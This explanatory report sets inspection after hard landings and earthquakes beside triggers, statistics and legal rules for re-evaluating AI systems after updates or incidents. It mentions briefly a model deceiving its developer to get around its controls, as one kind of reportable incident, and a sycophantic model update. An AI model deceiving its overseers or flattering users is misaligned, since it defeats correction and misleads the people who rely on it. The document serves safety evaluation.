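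Airlines plan scheduled inspections for ordinary loads, so they also inspect aircraft after unusual events. They inspect for damage from a hard landing if the pilot reports one or the recorded acceleration exceeds the manufacturer's limit. Mechanics typically look first for visible signs of overload, such as fuel leaks, wrinkled skin, missing rivets and damage to the landing gear or engine mounts. If they find any, they open panels and examine the parts underneath.

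This saves a lot of work if serious hidden damage usually comes with some visible damage. But the trigger can miss an overload. A recorder that samples acceleration a few times a second may miss a brief peak, and a sensor near the middle of the aircraft does not measure the load on each leg of the landing gear. An aircraft that lands on one side first may overload that leg while the measured acceleration stays within the limit.

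Visible signs are even less reliable on carbon-fiber composites, which are layers of fiber in hardened resin. A dropped tool can separate the layers inside a panel but leave a dent less than a millimeter deep, because the surface springs back. The panel may then buckle under a smaller load. US aviation guidance therefore expects a structure with barely visible damage to keep its full design strength for the life of the aircraft. That strength is normally enough to carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Manufacturers can allow obvious damage to weaken a structure more, because somebody should find it soon. A heavy blow from a ground vehicle could do more damage than the designers allowed for and still leave little trace, so the driver has to report it.

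### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu at 24,000 feet when about 5.5 meters of its upper fuselage tore away. *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that 95 people were on board. The decompression swept one flight attendant out of the aircraft, and investigators presumed her dead. Eight other people suffered serious injuries, but the pilots landed safely on Maui. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 737-200*, a passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but did not tell the crew.

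The aircraft had made nearly 90,000 flights, more than the 75,000 that Boeing had planned for. Its skin was made of overlapping sheets, bonded and riveted together. The NTSB (1989) found that early production problems had weakened the bonding, which led to corrosion and premature fatigue. As the bonding failed, the rivets had to carry more of the load, and small cracks grew from one rivet hole after another until they joined.

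Boeing's engineers had expected a tear to stop before it was about a meter long. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, explains that they had not originally allowed for many small cracks close together. Each crack's neighbors weakened the metal around it, so calculating the growth of any one crack alone would have overestimated how long the joint would last.

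The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance program for failing to find the damage. It also criticized the FAA for not requiring inspection of all the joints Boeing had proposed inspecting, and found that neither Boeing nor the FAA had arranged a permanent repair for the weak bonding. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reports that a piece of skin the airline had repaired still contained cracks under, between and beside the patches. Aloha's president replied that substantial evidence showed the cracks were not detectable. If he was right, inspecting more often by the same method would have helped little, and a permanent repair was even more necessary.

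After the accident, the FAA required airlines to modify or replace many known weak points at set ages instead of inspecting them indefinitely. Congress passed the Aging Aircraft Safety Act in 1991. Under an FAA rule completed in 2005, older airliners need an inspection and a review of their records after 14 years in service and then at least every seven years. A 2010 rule deals with widespread cracking of the kind that destroyed Aloha's joint. Manufacturers must set a maximum number of flights or flying hours for which they have evidence that inspections and repairs will prevent such cracking. Airlines can't fly an aircraft beyond that limit without new evidence, even if it has passed every inspection.

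### When shaking shuts down a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants have two earthquake limits. The operating basis earthquake is the strongest shaking that designers reasonably expected during the plant's life. The design basis earthquake is stronger, and equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely must still work after it. US plants must shut down if the shaking exceeds the operating basis earthquake.

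EPRI's *Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Response to an Earthquake* (2015), a manual from the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, gives a test with two parts. The first is a response spectrum, which shows how strongly simple structures with different natural frequencies would shake. The main comparison covers frequencies between 2 and 10 cycles per second, where shaking is most likely to damage the plant. The second part is the cumulative absolute velocity:

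CAV = Σ ∫ |acceleration| d*t*

The operator adds this up over one-second intervals, leaving out any interval in which the acceleration never exceeds 0.025 *g* (*g* is the acceleration of gravity). The limit is 0.16 *g*-seconds. Shaking that averages 0.1 *g* would reach it after 1.6 seconds, while a brief spike of 0.3 *g* might stay well below it. The shaking must exceed both the spectrum limit and the CAV limit to count as stronger than the operating basis earthquake. If the plant has no suitable instrument for measuring CAV, EPRI tells the operator to assume that the shaking exceeded the CAV limit, unless the operator can justify not doing so.

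Staff should have these results within about four hours. Meanwhile, they walk through the accessible parts of the plant, which should take about eight hours. Significant damage also requires a shutdown. Before shutting down a reactor that is still running, staff check the equipment needed to shut it down, since the earthquake may have damaged pumps or power supplies that were idle at the time.

### How the inspection widens

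Once the plant is shut down, engineers inspect a sample of equipment they chose before the earthquake. The sample covers every major type and favors the items most likely to be damaged, such as those on upper floors. It also includes fragile things like ceilings and ceramic insulators, which should break first. Engineers record the condition of the sample beforehand so they can tell new cracks from old ones.

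If they find significant damage to important equipment, they extend the inspection to all accessible safety equipment. If the damage is limited to one type of equipment and has a specific cause, such as missing anchor bolts, they can instead correct that type throughout the plant. The table simplifies EPRI's recommendations for shaking above the operating limit.

| What engineers find | Shaking within the design limit | Shaking above the design limit |
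|---|---|---|
| No damage to equipment important for safe operation | Inspect the sample | Inspect the sample, and plan how to assess new equipment against the stronger shaking |
| Damage to sturdy equipment, but none to safety equipment | Inspect all accessible safety equipment | Also inspect the reactor cooling system, test for hidden damage and analyze the loads, partly after restart |
| Clear damage to safety equipment | Also inspect the reactor cooling system, find the cause and test for hidden damage | Also open the reactor, test the containment building for leaks and analyze the loads before restart |

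The approach works if fragile equipment fails before strong equipment and damage leaves visible signs. A brittle structure can violate both conditions. For example, EPRI treats a new crack in concrete as significant if it is wider than about 1.5 millimeters, but the widest crack that Coatsworth measured in the CTV building's main walls was 0.35 millimeters.

### North Anna in 2011

On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about 18 kilometers from the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia. Both reactors were at full power and shut down automatically within seconds. The plant lost its outside power supply, and its emergency diesel generators started. *Mineral, Virginia USA MW 5.8 Earthquake of 2011* (2015), by Bhargava, Heacock and Hendrixson, who worked for the plant's owner, Dominion, gives the measurements from the base of one reactor's containment building.

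| Direction | Peak acceleration | Design limit for the peak | CAV (limit 0.16) | Length of strong shaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | 0.264 *g* | 0.12 *g* | 0.172 *g*-seconds | 1.0 second |
| East–west | 0.109 *g* | 0.12 *g* | 0.125 *g*-seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Vertical | 0.118 *g* | 0.08 *g* | 0.110 *g*-seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The north–south peak was more than twice the design limit but very brief. At the frequencies most likely to damage equipment, the shaking exceeded the design spectrum by an average of only 12% in that direction and 21% vertically. The CAV exceeded its limit in one direction, by less than 10%.

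The earthquake was the first to exceed the design limit of an operating US reactor. However, at a meeting that October, Dominion told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the original limit allowed for about one in six strong earthquakes to exceed it.

Dominion had to prove that the earthquake had not impaired anything needed for safe operation. The NRC's *North Anna Power Station Restart Action Plan* (2011) allowed the company to do this through inspections, tests, calculations or a combination. The NRC also planned its own inspections, and cited international guidance that such strong shaking could cause hidden damage.

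### Ruling out hidden damage

Staff completed the first inspection within eight hours and found mostly minor damage, but according to notes from an NRC site visit, they did not go inside the containment buildings. Under the 1989 version of EPRI's guidelines, Dominion could have followed this with a fairly short inspection and routine tests, then restarted the reactors. In the transcript of NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 590th Meeting* (2012), Gene Grecheck, a Dominion vice president, said the company did much more because nobody had been through this before and it wanted more evidence for itself and for the NRC.

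Engineers looked where the earthquake was most likely to have caused hidden damage. They dug down to pipes between buildings, because the buildings could have moved in different directions and strained the pipes. They entered an underground cooling-water tunnel and cleaned parts of its walls to look for cracks. One reactor was due for refueling, so they removed its fuel early and examined every assembly with cameras. They also paid special attention to 13 groups of components that a 1990s review had identified as least resistant to strong earthquakes.

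Staff ran more than 600 tests of pumps, valves, instruments and other equipment. They checked whether each item passed and compared the results with tests from before the earthquake. The comparison could reveal a pump that still met its requirement but had become noticeably worse. At the NRC's request, the reactors' manufacturer, Westinghouse, calculated the loads on parts inside the reactors and found that the parts could have withstood higher loads.

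None of this work revealed earthquake damage to the safety systems. *GI 199 and 2011 Mineral, VA Earthquake Impact to North Anna* (Li and Manoly, 2012) reports that elsewhere, interior walls had hairline cracks, a tank's concrete base had chipped, and 25 of 27 upright casks of used fuel had slid, one of them by 11.4 centimeters. Li and Manoly, who worked for the NRC, attribute the good result to the brief shaking and the large safety margins in the plant's design.

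The investigation did find a latent fault that the earthquake had not caused. One of the emergency diesel generators leaked coolant after running for a while, and staff had to shut it down. Someone had installed a flange incorrectly during earlier maintenance. A test that only started the generator would have missed the leak, much as short tests miss some faulty processors.

Dominion initially thought that the loss of outside power had stopped the reactors. Detailed records showed that the neutron detectors had triggered the shutdown about a second earlier, because the shaking had disturbed their readings.

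### Work after the restart

The NRC allowed the reactors to restart on 11 November, after 80 days. By then Dominion had spent $21 million and more than 100,000 hours of work. It still had to complete longer-term studies, including one on fatigue. Engineers compared the earthquake's loads at fatigue-sensitive points in the pipes with those in earlier fatigue calculations, and found that the earthquake had used up an insignificant part of the pipes' life. They couldn't have established this by visual inspection, because fatigue can use up much of a part's life before a crack is visible.

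The calculations also gave two apparent false alarms, indicating that the earthquake had overloaded the anchors of some electrical cabinets and exceeded the resistance of two large water tanks to overturning. Engineers inspected the anchorages in detail and found no damage. Bhargava and colleagues considered much of the longer-term work redundant because it had not made the plant safer. Dominion had paid for the work and had an interest in that conclusion, but the NRC had also been willing to let the reactors run while the work continued.

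The seven reactors at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant stayed shut much longer after an earthquake in 2007. They took between 22 and 40 months to restart, although EPRI reports no damage to their safety equipment either. EPRI argues that agreed procedures and records from before the earthquake could have saved many months. Preparation would have helped at North Anna too, where the earthquake recorders dated from the early 1970s and could not produce results quickly.

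The NRC's *Pre-Earthquake Planning, Shutdown, and Restart of a Nuclear Power Plant* (2020) updates and combines the agency's earlier guides on shutdown and restart. An international standard, ISO (2024), also covers both decisions, but it does not apply to earthquakes stronger than the plant's design limit, such as the one at North Anna.

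## When a quick pass should lead to a full evaluation

After an earthquake, nuclear plant staff can compare the measured shaking with the plant's limits to decide how thoroughly to inspect, even if they haven't found any damage yet. AI operators have no comparable limits for their systems, so when a system passes a rapid check, they have to judge how likely a serious fault still is and whether finding it would justify a full re-evaluation.

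### How AI systems differ from buildings, aircraft and reactors

| | Buildings, aircraft and reactors | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Engineers can't duplicate the damaged object | Operators can copy the weights and harness, and test the copy as harshly as they like |
| Going back | Repair only | Rollback to an earlier version, if the operator kept it |
| Repeating the event | Only by simulation | Replay from a stored transcript, many times |
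| Wear | Approximate laws for fatigue and crack growth | No known law |
| Load | Acceleration, stress, number of flights | No agreed measure |
| Critical parts | Drawings and load calculations | Known for the harness, mostly unknown inside the model |

Rollback makes it much easier to wait for a full evaluation. When a city closes a building, the tenants may have nowhere to go, but the furniture shop can put last month's agent back in service while engineers spend three weeks on the new one. During the delay, the shop goes without only the new version's improvements. Rollback doesn't help if the old version has the same fault or depends on a rented model that the provider has withdrawn.

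The lack of a fatigue law is a harder problem. Running a model doesn't wear out its weights, so counting requests is far less informative than counting an aircraft's flights. Edits, new instructions and stored notes do build up, and an operator can count them, but nobody knows how to estimate the damage from the count. The editing method AlphaEdit, for example, broke down much sooner in one experiment than in another.

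There is no agreed measure of load either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed regulatory framework, points out that there are no agreed ways to evaluate even loss of control or the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons.

An engineer can tell from the drawings which columns hold up a building, but nobody can yet reliably identify the equivalent parts of a large model's weights. However, the operator knows which parts of the harness can do the most damage, such as the tool that sends refunds, and can test those first.

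### Which inspection practices carry over

Event-based triggers work well for AI. At North Anna, the strength of the shaking was reason enough for a deeper inspection, although staff had found mostly minor damage. An AI operator can likewise list events that trigger a full re-evaluation whatever the rapid check finds, such as new weights, access to a powerful new tool, or a serious incident with a similar model.

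Because nobody can calculate accumulated damage, the operator should also limit the number of small changes between full re-evaluations. The shop might fully re-evaluate its agent after ten edits to the agent's instructions or after six months, whichever comes first. These limits are guesses, whereas airlines base their inspection intervals on measured crack growth. If a full re-evaluation finds a serious fault that the rapid checks missed, the shop should tighten the limits. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* also recommends periodic audits after deployment, because updates and changes in the data can introduce new biases.

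A pass should lapse after a new shock, since the green placard on the Canterbury Television building didn't show how it would fare in the next earthquake. Many AI operators change something every day, so if they applied this rule strictly, they would never have a valid pass. They can instead cancel only the results that a change could affect. A change to the shop's refund software cancels the results on refunds but not those on delivery questions, while new weights cancel everything. A pass can also lapse when the system hasn't changed, such as when a newly published method of attack makes last week's security test obsolete.

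Engineers looking for fractured welds open some joints that appear sound. Similarly, an AI operator could fully re-evaluate a random sample of the updates that passed the rapid check. This would catch some faults and show how often the rapid check gives a false clear. But ruling out a false-clear rate above 3.4% with 95% confidence would take 87 re-evaluations that found no faults, even if re-evaluation never missed a fault. Few operators could do that many alone, so they would have to pool their results. Reading a few randomly chosen transcripts that the automatic filter discarded is a form of sampling that takes less work.

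Precise wording takes almost no effort. The shop could record that version 14 of its agent correctly handled 40 bank-card refunds on 3 March, that nobody tested gift cards, and that the result no longer applies if the model, instructions or refund software change. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code similarly requires providers to explain to regulators why a model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

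### The chance of a fault after a pass

Suppose 10% of systems have a serious fault before the check, and the check has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 systems, the check passes 30 of the 100 faulty ones and 855 of the 900 sound ones. So 30 of the 885 passes, or 3.4%, are false clears. A system that the check flags has a 61% chance of having a serious fault.

A full re-evaluation is worth its cost if

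*P* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *P* is the chance of a fault after the pass, *d* is the chance that the full re-evaluation finds it, *L* is the loss that finding it would avert, and *C* is the cost of the re-evaluation, including any lost service. If the re-evaluation is sure to find the fault, *d* is 1, and the loss must be more than 1/*P* times the cost. With *P* at 3.4%, that is about 30 times. After a flag it is only 1.6 times.

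The table changes one number at a time and keeps *d* at 1.

| Assumption | Chance of a fault after a pass | Loss averted must exceed the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3.4% | 30 |
| 1% of systems faulty before the check | 0.3% | 315 |
| 50% faulty before the check | 24% | 4 |
| Sensitivity of 30% | 7.6% | 13 |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 0.6% | 172 |
| Specificity of 80% | 4.0% | 25 |
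| Specificity of 99% | 3.3% | 31 |

The chance of a fault before the check matters most in deciding whether a pass should lead to a full evaluation. Specificity hardly affects that decision, because most sound systems pass anyway, but it does affect how many false alarms staff have to investigate.

The loss averted is smaller than the total harm a fault could do. If the harm would be spread evenly over a year, and the system stays in service during a two-month re-evaluation, finding the fault averts at most ten-twelfths of that harm. In the starting example, the required factor rises from 30 to 35. If the re-evaluation finds only half of the faults that the rapid check missed, the factor is 59. Finding only half may well be realistic, because faults that one search has already missed are probably harder to find than most.

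Suppose a full re-evaluation would cost the furniture shop $6,000, and double refunds on gift-card orders would cost it $225 a day, or about $82,000 a year. If a routine update passes the quick check, the chance of this fault is still 3.4%, so a perfect re-evaluation would avert an expected loss of about $2,800 and isn't worth the money. After an incident, the chance despite a pass is 24%, so the re-evaluation would avert an expected loss of nearly $20,000 and is worth the money. But if the shop's bookkeeper would notice the losses within three months anyway, the expected loss averted drops to about $4,900, which is less than the re-evaluation would cost.

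Restricting the system may be better than either choice. For example, having a person approve the shop's few gift-card refunds might cost $1,400 a year. This would address the fault the shop suspects, but not others that a full re-evaluation might uncover.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

Nobody has published reliable general figures for how often AI updates contain serious faults, or how many of those faults rapid checks catch. Nobody knows how much an incident raises the chance of a fault, either.

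Specificity is the easiest to measure, because the operator can run the check repeatedly on versions it has good reason to think are sound. To estimate sensitivity, it can plant faults in copies of the system, much as aviation engineers give inspectors parts with known cracks. If the check catches 14 of 20 planted faults, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. If 10% of systems are faulty before the check, the chance of a fault after a pass could then be anywhere from 1.4% to 6%, and the required factor from 17 to 73. The sensitivity estimate is probably also too high, because engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

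Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of the chance that a fault was missed. If a missed fault could cause $10 million of avoidable harm and a thorough re-evaluation costs $50,000, the loss is 200 times the cost. The re-evaluation is then worth doing unless the chance of finding a fault is below 0.5%, and few operators could show that after an incident. If the loss is only five times the cost, the chance has to exceed 20%, which is unlikely after a routine update has passed a quick check. The missing measurements matter most for decisions that fall between these two cases.

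### Laws that demand speed

Several laws and codes set deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Rule | Who must report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
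| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and the rules for these systems take effect in stages. Under the Act's reporting rules, a provider can submit an incomplete first report (European Commission, *Article 73*). Companies that use a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident "immediately". In its draft guidance, the Commission interprets this as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

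California and New York define a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives them 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. Strong evidence from a rapid check can therefore start the reporting period before anyone has confirmed an incident.

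Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to make sure before the deadline that they can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident. Both states define these incidents narrowly, as harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a loss of control or after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. Faults like those in Anthropic's servers in 2025 would not count, nor would a double refund. Neither law requires reports from companies that only use other developers' models.

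The New York report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to identify the cause, and in both states the developer can amend the report later. Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception should protect a developer that revises an honest early diagnosis, as Anthropic did in 2026, and it gives companies a good reason to describe early conclusions as provisional.

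### Laws that demand depth

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. This assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and for most uses the provider carries it out itself. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. Because the definition depends on the effects of the change, a provider may need to do some testing to find out whether a new assessment is required.

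Under the EU code, a provider must complete the full risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially alters what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For most risks and methods, the code describes at least 20 business days as a suitable period for evaluators to design, run and analyze their tests. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the code's requirements go far beyond current industry practice.

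Providers can skip some of this work, such as the evaluation by outside experts, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code was published. This requirement limits the risk of a long chain of models, each considered safe only because it is similar to the one before. If the reference model no longer qualifies, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

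However, the comparison relies partly on short capability benchmarks, on which the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A model that has become worse at refusing harmful requests could easily meet that condition. The provider must also know of no differences in behavior or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, but this doesn't rule out latent faults, which the provider doesn't know about. The code's best protection against cumulative degradation is its requirement that providers generally update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as models that haven't changed.

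California and New York require a new public report before or at the release of a "substantially modified" frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they also set their own criteria for when a modification is substantial. If a developer compares each version only with the previous one, ten small changes might never require a new report. Measuring the total change since the last full assessment would be safer, and neither law's wording prevents a developer from doing so.

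From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to review their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage required auditors to examine the company's internal controls and any departures from the law, but not to retest the model. Such an audit could reveal that a company ignored its own triggers for retesting, but it would be much less likely to find a fault in a model that the company had tested as promised.

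### Developers' own triggers

Most of developers' published triggers concern new capabilities rather than damage. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its framework from the same year, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework starts with automated tests, and a result above a set threshold leads to a "deep dive", which can involve outside experts. Companies revise these policies often, so the numbers may no longer apply.

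Anthropic's rule measured the increase in compute since the last comprehensive assessment, so smaller increases could add up and trigger a new one. Two threefold increases in a row would trigger an assessment because together they make a ninefold increase, although neither would be enough alone. But compute would have been a poor trigger for evaluating OpenAI's sycophantic update, which changed the model's manner and probably took little extra compute. An operator also needs triggers based on behavior, such as a rise in complaints or a change in how often the model refuses requests.

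### Where speed and depth conflict

Reporting deadlines interfere less with a thorough investigation because regulators accept incomplete first reports. The EU code also asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved. But under the AI Act, national authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report on a high-risk system, before a 20-day evaluation could finish.

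Requiring a full assessment before release can delay repairs. Under the EU code, a provider must update its risk assessment "within a reasonable amount of time" after an incident, but it must finish the full assessment before releasing a repair that materially changes the model. The faulty version could therefore stay in service for weeks while the repaired one is being assessed. The provider can avoid this by restricting the model or returning to a version it has already assessed, and it must take such action if it concludes the risks are unacceptable.

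The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to start investigating without delay. Until they have told the authorities, they can't alter the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's guidance on incidents repeats this restriction, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Engineers can usually comply by experimenting on a saved copy of the system. A copy is less useful if the fault depends on a particular chip or on what else the server is doing, as with the Anthropic compiler bug that could disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

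US rules for medical devices reduce the conflict by letting the tests be settled in advance. In 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and states how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. If a change is in the plan and passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumors in scans might get approval to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level.

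In its 2024 guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each modified version with the unmodified device and to consider the combined effect of all the planned changes. This guards against small losses that add up, but the plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw. An emergency repair after an unexpected failure will often fall outside it, and the manufacturer must then decide whether the repair needs a new application. The AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider specified the changes in its original assessment.
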